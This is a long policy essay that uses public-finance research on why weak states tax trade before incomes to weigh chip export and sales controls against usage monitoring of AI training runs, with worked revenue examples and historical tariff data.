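# Chokepoint controls or usage monitoring for AI compute: what weak states' preference for tariffs over income taxes suggests

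## The tax argument and the compute question

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through computing power, or compute, which developers need in large amounts to build and run advanced models. Its advocates argue that governments can count and control chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. A similar idea appeared earlier in public finance. States with few officials and poor records have tended to tax goods at the border first, where physical goods pass through a handful of ports, and incomes only later.

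A government can collect tariffs at its ports, or it can tax incomes, which requires a return from every household and some way to check it. A government worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, has a similar choice. It can use chokepoint controls, which apply where few firms or places handle the flow of chips, for example by counting the chips that a few companies sell. Or it can use usage monitoring, which means checking what developers do with their chips, for example by requiring them to report every large training run and finding some way to verify the reports. The question is whether the reasons that push weak states towards tariffs are also good reasons to prefer chokepoint controls.

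### Why weak states tax the border

A tariff is a tax on imports, and an income tax is a tax on what people or firms earn. The thing taxed, here imports or income, is called the tax base. Fiscal capacity is a state's ability to collect the taxes it sets, given its records, staff and powers of enforcement. Besley and Persson (2013), in *Taxation and Development*, point out that fiscal capacity can't be measured from revenue alone, because a government may choose to tax less than it could.

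They treat trade taxes and income taxes as opposite extremes. To collect a trade tax, officials need to see what moves through the major ports. Smuggling happens, but ports are still far easier to monitor than a whole economy. An income tax needs trained inspectors, records and a way to check one record against another, and much of the cost comes before the first tax payment. Even at ports, volumes are easier to inspect than values, which may be why so many border taxes are a fixed sum per unit rather than a percentage of the price.

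Revenue data fit this argument. Around the year 2000, poor countries relied on trade taxes and rich ones on income taxes. In 18 countries with long records, income taxes grew from about 5 percent of revenue in 1900 to about half by the end of the century. But Besley and Persson argue that whether governments invest in fiscal capacity depends partly on politics, not just on poverty, and that at any given income level, countries with stronger checks on their rulers collect more. So a tariff may mean that a state cannot observe incomes, or that it never invested in learning how.

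### What there is to count

To train a model, a developer runs a learning algorithm over a large body of data, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model for users. Both require enormous amounts of arithmetic. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs (floating-point operations). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations.

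Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The research group Epoch AI takes a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are rated speeds, and actual speeds on real workloads will differ.

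H100-equivalents measure capacity, while FLOP measure work done. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or half as many for 200 days. A chip count therefore puts an upper limit on what its user could have trained but doesn't establish what the user did train.

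*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for counting chips. It argues that compute has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack. Compute is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in a large industrial building. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because chips have known specifications and officials can count them. And its supply is concentrated, with one or two companies controlling some steps. Several of the paper's nineteen authors were at OpenAI at the time, and a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, calls suspicion about that healthy.

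All four are properties of hardware. Sastry and colleagues were more careful in what they claimed about the use of hardware than some of the people who cite them. They noted that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it, and that most data centres also run work unrelated to AI. In a footnote, they distinguished the capacity of a cluster, which is easy to state, from the compute used for a particular model, for which the measures were "not yet fully standardized". Customs officers have a similar problem with volumes and values.

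### From chip designer to developer

An AI chip passes through several hands before anyone trains a model on it, and a government can see different things at each stage.

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* repeats an estimate that it has 88 percent of the world market in graphics processors for AI. But Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and puts most of them in its own data centres, so counting only Nvidia's sales would miss a large part of the world's capacity. Fabrication is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government with access to these firms' books, or with power over their exports, could estimate fairly well how many chips are made each quarter.

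Chips are a little harder to track at the next stage, where other companies build them into servers. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, but Epoch AI warns that this customer can be a server assembler, and the machines may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later. There are few final buyers, however. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data centre revenue.

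Most of those buyers are cloud providers, which rent out computing power over a network. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All but Meta rent out part of what they own. The providers' buildings need permits and power connections, which authorities can inspect. The providers also know how many chips each customer has, of what type, when the customer uses them and how much internet traffic goes in and out, which no customs officer could know.

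This makes the cloud provider an odd case for the comparison with taxes. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman distinguish two powers that come with control of a hub: watching what flows through it and cutting someone off. A cloud provider has both. It is a chokepoint because there are few providers, and it can also see how its customers use compute, much as an employer can see what its workers earn. Economists who study taxation call it third-party reporting when a tax office gets information about a taxpayer from someone else, such as an employer.

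The developer, at the end of the chain, knows what it trained and how, but outsiders can see least at this stage. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so Epoch's researchers work backwards from electric power and spending, with some guesswork.

### Owning chips and using them

Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A register of chip owners would therefore list very few chips under either company's name. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic to about 1.2 million. The ranges are wide, with OpenAI's running from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

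The error runs the other way for the owners. Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had access to perhaps 1.6 million of them, and the rest went to cloud customers and Google's other products. Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million, and the median estimates for the five big US developers that Epoch AI covers add up to only about 6 million. Adding medians is crude, but the gap is large enough to show that most AI chips were used for something other than frontier AI.

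Chips can also start serving a different developer without changing owner or crossing a border. SpaceX, for example, which absorbed the developer xAI, built data centres for its own models and has since begun to rent some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Five premises

The argument from taxes to compute needs five things to be true, or true enough.

1. The flow is cheaper to observe than the use. Chip sales already leave a trail of invoices, accounts and export papers, which companies keep for their own reasons. Nobody outside the developers keeps comparable books on training runs, though cloud providers hold part of what such books would contain.

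2. The flow is a fair proxy for what matters. Tax collectors have it easy here. A treasury wants revenue, and money from imported cloth spends as well as money from wages. An AI regulator has no use for a chip count as such; it cares about what someone trained or deployed. The run of 10^26 operations worked out above would take less than 2 percent of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Some worrying models may need far less, too. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which outperformed people at predicting protein structures after fewer than 10^23 operations of training.

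3. Leakage is tolerable. A customs service that loses a tenth of imports to smugglers loses about a tenth of the duty, and the state carries on. Diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or place the rules forbid, may not scale like that. It might make no difference at all, or it might supply the one training run that the rule existed to prevent. Some 29,000 H100s would do for a run of 10^26 operations, and one estimate of smuggling into China in 2024 exceeds 100,000 chips.

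4. One check at entry is enough. An importer pays duty on a bale of cloth once, and the state can then forget about the cloth. A chip goes on working for years after it clears customs, and its owner can sell it, move it or rent it to a stranger. Someone in a forbidden country can also use it by remote access, that is, over a network from a data centre elsewhere, a route that BIS (2026), the US export control agency, set out to close with a rule in November.

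5. The side costs are acceptable, at least next to those of the alternative. Tariffs distort trade, and poor states put up with that for want of anything better. Chip controls give the target country a reason to build its own industry, and China has answered them with controls on the raw materials of chipmaking. Usage monitoring has different costs, mainly to privacy and trade secrets. In the United States the law may also divide it in two: *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, finds weaker privacy protection for routine usage figures than for encrypted content.

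It is possible to accept some of the premises and reject others. Someone could agree that chips are easy to count and still think the count nearly useless, because the dangerous use happens years later in a rented data centre. A rough proxy with a lot of leakage might be good enough for a government that only wants to slow a rival down, but a government trying to make sure that nobody anywhere trains a certain kind of model needs much stronger versions of the second, third and fourth premises.

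### Whose capacity is weak?

The tax argument is about weak states, and it is unclear which actor in AI resembles one. The United States collected about 30 percent of its national income in taxes at the turn of the millennium, so if it cannot observe training runs, the cause is not a general lack of administrative capacity.

The agency that licenses exports is one candidate for the weak part of the state, but chokepoint controls depend on it. It corresponds to the customs house in the tax comparison, so the argument requires it to be the competent part of the state. That competence is in doubt. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chip diversion. If the agency can't track a chip past its first buyer, its weakness counts against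 chokepoint controls.

A national AI regulator seems closer to a weak state that has a customs service but no income tax inspectors. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes AI oversight as short of money, struggling to compete with companies for skilled staff, and reliant on auditing techniques still in their infancy. Tax authorities, by contrast, already know how to assess, collect and audit. But a rich government may lack AI inspectors simply because it has not hired any, and Besley and Persson's account of capacity as an investment applies with some force. The shortage may therefore be a reason to count chips only until the government has inspectors.

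The closest match to a weak state is an international body with no inspectors of its own, which would know only what its member states chose to tell it. An article in Lawfare argues that effective compute governance has to be international because the industry is. Such a body may only be able to count chips from a few manufacturers. But it would also have no customs service, so even for that count it would have to rely on the customs services of the countries where the manufacturers are based.

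No published work seems to compare the choice between tariffs and income taxes with the choice between chip controls and usage monitoring. The closest is a forum post, *The economics of compute export controls* (Hwang 2026), in which an economist in the Canadian government applies trade policy to chips. Hwang argues that a bigger price gap across a barrier brings more evasion, and that governments lack "compute accounts" to match their national accounts. A reader replied that very little is known even about which companies rent which chips from whom. However, Hwang's subject is barriers to trade, not what a state can observe. Sastry and colleagues use uranium as their analogy. They liken their governance "capacities" to state capacity in a footnote but don't develop the comparison.

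A third group of writers wants to tax AI itself. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a charge on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The cloud provider would count the tokens and report the total to the government. This third-party reporting is a form of usage monitoring, so the proposal fits poorly with the view that the lesson of taxation is for states to stay at the border. Applying any lesson from taxation to compute means drawing an inference from work on how states tax to work on how they might govern chips, and neither literature has tested that inference.

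## Economic models: when the easily observed base is the better choice

### How fiscal capacity limits a tax

Poor countries often have income tax laws much like those of rich countries. Besley and Persson compared top income tax rates in 67 countries in the 1990s and found about the same spread among rich and poor countries, although the rich countries collect far more. They attribute much of this revenue gap to weak compliance and use a model to explain why a government might tolerate it.

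Each tax base in the model has its own level of fiscal capacity. Taxpayers can hide part of what they owe, for instance by dealing in cash, but each additional unit costs more to hide, so they stop when that cost equals the tax saved. Inspectors and records raise the cost of hiding. If a government has no capacity for some base, hiding is free, everyone hides everything, and the official rate has no effect.

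The limit is easier to see in an earlier version of the model, from *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2007). That version is built around an informal economy that the tax office can't reach. Anyone can move there and keep a certain fraction of their earnings. If moving costs people 30 percent of their income, a government that sets a tax of 35 percent will collect nothing. The 30 percent is the government's fiscal capacity, and it depends on what earlier governments spent on tax offices.

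Larger increases in that limit cost more. A state may also face a fixed cost the first time it taxes a given base, and this cost is large for an income tax and small or absent for taxes collected at the border. The gain from an income tax grows with wages, so a country may sensibly do without one while it is poor and introduce one as it gets richer.

Governments in the model also have to invest one period before they use the capacity, without knowing how badly they will need the money or who will be in office to spend it. A government that expects to lose power has less reason to build a tax office that its rivals will use. The prospect of war gives it more reason to build one, because everyone wants the defence. Britain introduced its income tax in 1798 under the pressure of war with France, and the United States introduced one in 1861, during its civil war.

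A government that wants to check AI training runs in an emergency has to hire and train the inspectors beforehand. The model probably understates the difficulty of doing this, because fiscal capacity in it never depreciates. Besley and Persson note in the published version that depreciation would complicate the algebra without changing the main results. That seems fair for tax offices, but a team that audits AI developers might have to relearn much of its job every year or two.

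### A worked example

A simple formula, which is cruder than the model, is enough to show why a small base can beat a large one:

net revenue = rate × base × (1 − share evaded) × (1 − collection cost)

Collection cost here means the share of the money collected that the government spends on collecting it. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Tariff | Income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 100 |
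| Rate | 20% | 10% |
| Share evaded | 10% | 70% |
| Collection cost | 4% | 20% |
| Net revenue | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The income tax has a base five times as large as the tariff's but yields about a third less. If its collection cost stays at 20 percent, it overtakes the tariff once evasion falls below about 57 percent. That assumption favors the income tax, since reducing evasion means paying inspectors. If collection cost rises to 30 percent as evasion falls, evasion has to drop to about 51 percent.

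The tariff's higher revenue is a poor guide to where to put the next inspector. Cutting evasion by one percentage point brings in 0.08 from the income tax and about 0.04 from the tariff, because there is much more income to find. The government should therefore rely on the tariff for now and spend its training budget on the income tax, unless income tax evaders are twice as expensive to catch. It can also levy both, which would raise 5.9 in the example.

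Similarly, counting chips may well give a government more information today than asking developers what they train, but an extra million dollars could still do more good if spent on learning to check what developers say. The two approaches compete for staff and money, but the models don't imply that a government must pick only one.

The formula also assumes that nothing else changes when the tax rate does, which is not true of any real tax. Suppose the government doubles the tariff to 40 percent, imports shrink from 20 to 15, and smugglers now carry 30 percent of them. Net revenue rises only from 3.5 to about 4.0. The formula leaves out the damage that a tax does to the economy, which is the main reason economists dislike tariffs.

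### Why economists dislike taxes on inputs

Suppose a tailor can buy imported cloth at 10 a roll or local cloth at 11. A 20 percent tariff raises the price of the import to 12, so the tailor buys local. The tariff raises no revenue, and the country has spent 11 on cloth it could have bought for 10. A tax on finished shirts would have raised money without changing where the tailor buys cloth.

*Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (Diamond and Mirrlees, 1971) proves that a government that needs revenue should keep production efficient, even though it can't avoid distorting what people buy. Production is efficient when the economy can't make more of one good without making less of another. If firms earn no pure profits, a tax on an input must change the prices of final goods. The government could instead tax the final goods directly, which would raise the same revenue with no greater change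 in prices and let firms choose their inputs by cost.

They treated foreign trade as one more way of turning some goods into others. A country too small to affect world prices should therefore put no tariff on inputs, and a tariff on final goods only if it matches the tax on the same goods made at home.

In *Coordinating Tariff Reduction and Domestic Tax Reform*, Keen and Ligthart (1999) showed that if a small open economy cuts a tariff and raises its consumption tax by the same amount, both welfare and revenue go up.

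In an example with invented numbers, a good costs 10 on the world market and carries a tariff of 2. Consumers buy 100 units at 12. Home producers make 40 of them, and the tariff on the other 60 raises 120. The government then replaces the tariff with a tax of 2 on every unit sold. Consumers still pay 12 and buy 100 units. Home producers now receive only 10 per unit, so they cut output to 30, but the tax applies to all 100 units and raises 200. The treasury gains 80 and the producers lose about 70. The difference comes from importing, at 10 each, ten units that had cost between 10 and 12 to make at home.

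Keen and Ligthart warned that the result holds only under increasingly strict conditions once the economy has imported inputs, firms with market power or goods that aren't traded internationally. All of this also assumes that the government can collect the consumption tax.

A chip is an input, like the tailor's cloth. A developer who can't buy the best chips may use more of a slower kind and burn more electricity for the same result. Production efficiency therefore implies that a government should leave chips alone and act on what people make with them. But Diamond and Mirrlees had to assume that other governments react in predictable ways, and they set strategic behaviour aside. That limits how far their theorem applies to export controls, which one government aims at another and to which the other responds.

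### What changes when firms can hide

Many governments took the advice. By April 2001, 123 countries had some form of value-added tax (VAT). Each registered firm charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT it paid on its purchases, so in principle only final consumers bear the tax. The IMF and the World Bank often made their loans conditional on lower trade taxes and a higher VAT.

In *On selective indirect tax reform in developing countries*, Emran and Stiglitz (2005) argued that the theory behind this advice left out the informal sector. They cite estimates that the shadow economy averaged 39 percent of GDP in developing countries around 1990, against 12 percent in the OECD. If unregistered workshops make all the home output in the example above, the new tax falls only on imports, as a tariff would, and revenue is back at 120.

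Their model covers a government that cuts the tariff on one good and makes up the lost revenue with VAT on another. The VAT pushes buyers towards goods from workshops that pay no tax. Whether the swap does net harm depends on which tax does more damage in raising the last unit of revenue. If the VAT applies to only a small volume of sales, the government has to raise its rate sharply to replace the lost tariff revenue, and the country can end up worse off. Extending the VAT to new goods can also do harm.

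Keen (2007), in *VAT, Tariffs, and Withholding*, replied that no real government runs the tax that Emran and Stiglitz modelled. Customs officers charge VAT on all importers. Registered firms get the money back but informal traders don't, so for them the VAT works just like a tariff. In developing countries, VAT collected at the border is commonly more than half of all VAT revenue, though the share ranges from about a third in Argentina to 83 percent in Guinea. Keen concludes that Emran and Stiglitz's argument weakens the standard advice much less than it might seem to.

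Keen also drew attention to a tool that theorists had ignored, the advance payment of income tax that many developing countries collect on imports. Importers can later set this payment against their tax bills. Burkina Faso charged 1 percent to importers with a taxpayer number and 5 percent to those without. Honest firms lose nothing in the end if refunds work, while firms that never file a return have in effect paid a tariff. Keen shows that a small country that sets both VAT and these advance payments at the right level does not need ordinary tariffs, even with a large informal sector. VAT alone is enough only under restrictive conditions.

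Haibara (2017) challenges Emran and Stiglitz's result in a different way. The loss in their model arises because consumers switch easily between formal and informal goods. Haibara shows that a reform designed to be neutral for consumption improves welfare.

Keen is more convincing about VAT as governments run it, but much of his case rests on collection at the port. Emran and Stiglitz had said in a footnote that a VAT on imports is a trade tax if competing home producers escape it, so the two sides disagree less about where a weak state should collect than about what to call the tax. The refund is the more useful part of Keen's paper for compute. A government could put a charge or a delay on every large purchase of chips and lift it for buyers who report how they use them, which would give buyers a reason to report. AI also has a counterpart to the informal sector in cloud providers that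 don't obey a reporting rule. If only some providers obey, the rule puts costs on them and may send the customers who most want to avoid it to the others.

### How much distortion is worth accepting

Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014), in *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity*, worked out how far a government should go in giving up efficient production to reduce evasion. A firm in their model chooses how much to produce and how much cost to report, and it can exaggerate its costs at some expense to itself. It pays

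tax = rate × (output − μ × reported costs)

where μ is the share of costs that the firm may deduct. If μ is 1, this is a tax on profit, and if μ is 0, it is a tax on turnover, meaning total sales.

Pakistan used both a profit tax, at 35 percent, and a turnover tax, at 0.5 percent in most of the years studied. A firm that invents 100 rupees of costs saves 35 rupees under the profit tax and nothing under the turnover tax. But the turnover tax discourages production a little, because it takes half a rupee of every 100 rupees of sales even if the firm barely breaks even.

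If the government can enforce the tax perfectly, it should tax profit to avoid distorting production, as Diamond and Mirrlees's work implies. If it can't, the best μ is always between 0 and 1. A small move from a pure profit tax towards a turnover tax reduces evasion straight away but hardly lowers output, because the first sales firms give up were barely worth making. How far the government should move towards turnover depends on how strongly evasion responds to the tax compared with output. Best and colleagues used Pakistani tax returns to estimate the evasion response.

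Turnover taxes have another drawback when firms buy from one another. The government taxes the cloth, then the shirt, then the shop's sale of the shirt, so the tax can add up over a long supply chain even though the rate is low.

This is the strongest support tax theory gives to chip controls, but it supports some controls much better than others. A register of large chip sales is like a turnover tax of 0.5 percent. It adds some paperwork and hardly changes what anyone builds, so even a small benefit can make it worthwhile. A ban on sales is more like a very high tax on the buyers it covers. The argument that a small distortion does almost no harm can't justify a ban, so its defenders need to show that it prevents a large harm.

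Best and colleagues took the government's ability to enforce taxes as given. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they say that this ability changes slowly and depends partly on things outside a government's control, and that the extra revenue from a turnover tax can help pay for development in the meantime. Chip controls raise no revenue unless they include a charge, so a government that relies on them would have to find other money for AI inspectors.

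### Lost revenue and leaked chips

So far the government has wanted money. A government that controls chips wants to prevent harm, and this changes what evasion costs.

Smuggling costs a treasury revenue in proportion to the total amount of goods smuggled, whether one gang smuggles them all or a thousand travellers each hide a bottle of perfume.

The harm from leaked chips may depend on how many the largest buyer gets. If 1 percent of 2 million controlled H100-equivalents leak to a single buyer, that buyer has 20,000, and if 2 percent leak, 40,000. Losing a second percent of customs revenue would hardly affect a budget, but leaking a second percent of the chips takes the buyer past the roughly 29,000 needed to do a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the 40,000 chips were split evenly among 40 buyers, none of them could finish such a run in less than about eight years.

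The threshold is soft because a buyer with fewer chips can complete the same run by taking longer. The buyer with 20,000 chips could do it in 145 days. For a determined buyer of that size, a control that works fairly well delays the run by 45 days but doesn't prevent it.

An enforcement agency that copies the customs service could therefore aim at the wrong thing. Suppose it cuts one buyer's illegal supply from 200,000 chips to 100,000. That would be a great success in tax collection, but the buyer would still have more than three times what the run requires. The agency might do better to ignore small smugglers and look for whoever is accumulating chips, which means tracking buyers as well as shipments.

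This contrast is limited for two reasons. First, nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies. If a government thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100,000 chips, every extra thousand chips in one buyer's hands raises the probability of disaster by one percentage point. The government's expected loss is then proportional to the leak, as with a tariff, although the actual loss will still be all or nothing. Second, some harms do grow with the number of chips. Someone who runs an existing model to send fraudulent messages can send about twice as many with twice the chips.

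### Taxing petrol to reduce pollution

Environmental economics has a closer model than the tariff. The textbook remedy for pollution is a Pigovian tax, a fee on each unit of emissions equal to the harm that unit causes. Arthur Pigou proposed it in 1920. To charge it on cars, a government would have to measure every car's emissions.

Eskeland and Devarajan (1995), in *Taxing Bads by Taxing Goods*, observed that most governments act on something other than pollution itself, such as fuel. They call such a charge presumptive because the government presumes the pollution from the activity. In their view, these policies save scarce monitoring and enforcement capacity but generally leave room for improvement.

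There is room for improvement because total emissions are the litres of fuel burned times the emissions per litre. A petrol tax gives drivers a reason to burn fewer litres but not to fit a catalytic converter, while a rule requiring converters makes each litre cleaner without giving drivers a reason to drive less. An emissions fee would encourage both cleaner cars and less driving. Eskeland and Devarajan's later book of the same title argues that combining the two kinds of measure can mimic the best emissions fee fairly well.

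*A Presumptive Pigovian Tax* (Eskeland 1994) estimates that in Mexico City the same reduction in emissions would cost 24 percent more without a petrol tax, because the government would have to get all of it from cleaner cars and fuels, including some very expensive improvements. Officials also don't know which trips people would rather give up than spend more on cleaning up, but the tax leads people to give up those trips, as Eskeland's working paper on the programme explains.

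A fuel tax is unfair to owners of clean cars, and drivers differ a great deal. In *Control of Car Pollution*, Fullerton and West (2010) simulated taxes on petrol, engine size and vehicle age, at the same rates for everyone. Some combinations still performed quite well.

How well a proxy works depends on how much the harm per unit varies between users, and a standard simplification makes this exact. Assume that every user cuts back by the same amount for each extra unit of tax. The best single tax rate is then the average harm per unit, and it achieves this share of what a perfectly targeted tax would achieve:

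share = (average harm)² ÷ average of (harm²)

If one car does harm of 1 per litre and another does harm of 3, the average harm is 2 and the average of the squares is 5. A plain petrol tax then gets 2²/5, or 80 percent, of the possible benefit without anyone measuring exhaust.

### Chips as a proxy for harm

Suppose 99 of 100 chip buyers do no harm and one does harm of 100 per chip. The average harm is then 1, and the average of the squares is 100. A uniform charge on chips achieves 1 percent of what a targeted one would, because it falls on the 99 harmless buyers too and barely discourages the dangerous one.

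These numbers are deliberately extreme, but AI chips do differ from petrol. Every litre of petrol pollutes, whereas most AI chips are used for work that doesn't worry a frontier regulator, and the same chip can be used for harmless work one week and dangerous work the next.

The control works better when officials know something about the buyers. Suppose they can narrow the suspects to ten of the hundred buyers and charge only those ten. The average harm within the group is 10, the average of the squares is 1,000, and the formula gives a share of 10 percent, which makes the control ten times as effective. Export licences work on this principle, since they depend on the buyer, the country and the type of chip. The size of a purchase helps too, because a hospital has no use for 30,000 H100s. But officials can learn only so much about a buyer at the time of sale. To narrow ten suspects to one,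 they need usage monitoring to find out what the ten are doing.

Mexico City's petrol tax was also meant to work alongside rules for cleaner cars. The counterpart for AI would be rules about what developers do with their chips, such as requiring them to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. If the analogy holds, chip controls and these rules are complements, and a government that relies on chip controls alone will achieve the same safety at a higher economic cost. The government needn't monitor every training run, just as Mexican officials didn't need to measure every car's exhaust all the time, but someone has to inspect some aspect of how the chips are used.

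The link between compute and capability also weakens as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a project that takes 29,000 H100s today will take 14,500 next year and about 3,600 in three years. A chip threshold that is right today will therefore become too loose, and the government may not notice, because developers have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret. Cars, by contrast, have mostly become cleaner because of regulation, so a petrol tax that was right when it was introduced became, if anything, too high.

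How much this matters depends on what the government wants to prevent. If it wants to keep a rival behind its own developers, a chip count can remain a good measure for a long time, provided that new methods reach both sides at about the same speed, because each side then gets more out of every chip and the ratio between them stays the same. If the government fears a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, a stable ratio does not stop the risk from growing. At the rate of improvement in the example, the government would have to halve each year the number of chips that any one buyer can obtain illegally just to keep the risk constant.

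## Tax records and field experiments: how states came to observe income

### Tariffs in the early United States

The early United States was a weak state that relied on tariffs. The second law of George Washington's presidency set import duties, and the fifth created a customs service to collect them. Madsen, Rotemberg and colleagues (2026), in *Tariffs and State Capacity*, put tariffs at around 90 percent of federal revenue until the Civil War. According to Davis's *Taxability and Trade*, tariffs still supplied the majority until 1914. By then, Congress had created a permanent income tax.

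Tariffs were also cheap to collect. Davis cites an estimate published by Balinky in 1958 that collection took 4 percent of gross tariff revenue, against 20 percent for direct taxes. But those direct taxes were mainly on land and persons, so the estimate doesn't compare a tariff with an income tax. An income tax would probably have cost even more to collect than a land tax, because land is easier for an assessor to find than income.

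Even customs duties, which were cheap to collect, required a lot of people. Customs staff grew from around 200 in 1816 to 2,000 by the 1840s, although the 1816 register listed only the senior officers, so the real growth was slower. Most of the new specialists weighed, measured or gauged particular goods. At the end of the period, only 24 employees were appraisers, who judged what a shipment was worth.

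Madsen and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how a government should write its tariff schedule when it can't trust importers. A percentage tariff gives importers a reason to understate values. A fixed sum per gallon or per pound is easier to check but falls hardest on the cheap varieties. Narrower categories, such as separate rates for coarse and fine wool, soften that effect, but officials need training to tell them apart. British mills made rolled iron bars look like hammered ones to get a lower rate, and according to an 1835 customs manual, the officer in charge of iron should know chemistry.

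In 1846 Congress replaced every fixed-sum tariff with a percentage for political reasons, and the paper uses this change as a test. It compares 13 goods that switched, nearly all of them drinks, with five whose earlier tariffs were not purely fixed. The reported value per unit of the goods that switched fell by roughly 40 percent relative to the others. Some of that drop could be honest, because the new tariff made cheap wine relatively cheaper and merchants may have imported more of it. But the drop remains after adjusting for this effect, and the total value of these imports fell slightly, when it should have risen if the honest explanation were right.

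The evidence is thin, covering only 18 goods. The Treasury secretary who compiled most of the figures in 1849 did so to support his officials' complaints of fraud, and he may have picked the goods where fraud was most obvious. Still, the same officers were inspecting the same barrels in the same ports before and after 1846, but the tax now depended on a price they couldn't see.

Modern data show that countries with worse trade records have fewer tariff rates and set fewer of them as fixed sums. Besley and Persson suggested roughly the opposite, that the weakest customs services would rely on fixed sums. Switzerland has over 1,600 distinct tariff rates, all fixed sums, while Senegal and Peru have fewer than five, all percentages. *Tariffs and State Capacity* explains the pattern by arguing that weak states lack the skill to sort goods into narrow categories. That matters for AI chips because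 export rules separate restricted chips from permitted ones by performance, so someone has to be able to identify which kind a shipment contains.

A rich country can run out of customs capacity too. In February 2025 the United States tried to end its tariff exemption for low-value parcels from China, but customs officers couldn't cope and the government soon reversed the decision. When it did end the exemption in May, it let importers pay a fixed rate per parcel.

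### Two routes away from tariffs

In the 18 countries with long tax records, income taxes began to appear in the middle of the nineteenth century, followed somewhat later by withholding, in which an employer deducts the tax from wages and pays it to the state. By about 1950 all 18 had an income tax, and every country whose dates Besley and Persson could verify also had withholding. Average tax revenue rose from around 10 percent of national income to around 25 percent over the century. The income tax's share jumped in both world wars and did not fall all the way back. Besley and Persson treat withholding as a requirement for taxing incomes on a mass scale, which suggests that the tax office did not learn to observe incomes by itself.

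Cagé and Gadenne (2018), in *Tax Revenues and the Fiscal Cost of Trade Liberalization, 1792-2006*, assembled tax data for 130 countries and found that poor countries have moved away from tariffs quite differently from how rich ones did. The difference is easy to miss because comparing rich and poor countries around 2000 shows much the same shift from tariffs to income taxes as following the older states over a century.

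In today's rich countries, trade taxes raised 1.4 percent of GDP in the 1860s and 1.6 percent in the 1970s, while total taxes rose from 9 to 22 percent, though only a handful of countries have records for the 1860s. These countries kept their tariffs and added other taxes. In today's low-income countries, trade taxes fell from 5.9 percent of GDP in the 1970s to 3.4 percent in the early 2000s, and total taxes fell from 15.6 to 14.9 percent. A falling tariff share of revenue is a poor measure of fiscal capacity, because the share fell in both groups but only the rich countries' figures are evidence that states learned to tax things that are harder to tax than trade.

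*Fiscal Capacity and Economic Development* (Besley 2010) compared about 100 countries to see what was associated with relying more on income taxes than on trade taxes. It measured this as the income tax's percentage of revenue minus the trade taxes' percentage, averaged over 1975 to 2000. Countries that had spent an extra tenth of their history in foreign wars scored about 10 points higher. After adjusting for income per head, the difference was about 3 points, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Countries with strong checks on the executive also scored higher, and the same adjustment roughly halved that difference but left it distinguishable from zero. In another version of the analysis, past wars were associated with more income taxation only in countries that had such checks.

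Besley called these results correlations, and they can't establish cause. A country may have built an income tax because it was rich, or it may have grown rich partly because the state could pay for roads and courts. Industrialisation could also have caused both by moving people from farms onto payrolls. Any of these explanations would produce the same chart, and we can't tell from any of them what a poor country would do if it lost its tariffs.

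### What happened when countries cut tariffs

Many poor countries did lose trade tax revenue, and the results are a better test, though still not an experiment. Cagé and Gadenne searched their data for periods in which trade taxes fell by at least 1 percent of GDP while imports did not fall as a share of GDP. The second condition is meant to exclude revenue lost because trade collapsed. They found 99 episodes, 67 of them after 1970. On average, trade taxes fell by 2.9 percent of GDP over 12 years, a loss equal to 17 percent of total tax revenue at the start.

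A country counts as having recovered once its total taxes return to their old share of GDP. This standard is generous because the share normally rises as countries develop. The table groups countries by their income when the episode began.

| Period and income group | Episodes | No fall in total taxes | Recovered within 5 years | Recovered within 10 years | No recovery on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
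| Before 1970, low | 7 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Before 1970, middle | 21 | 71% | 75% | 80% | 10% |
| Before 1970, high | 4 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Since 1970, low | 37 | 41% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Since 1970, middle | 28 | 54% | 54% | 65% | 32% |
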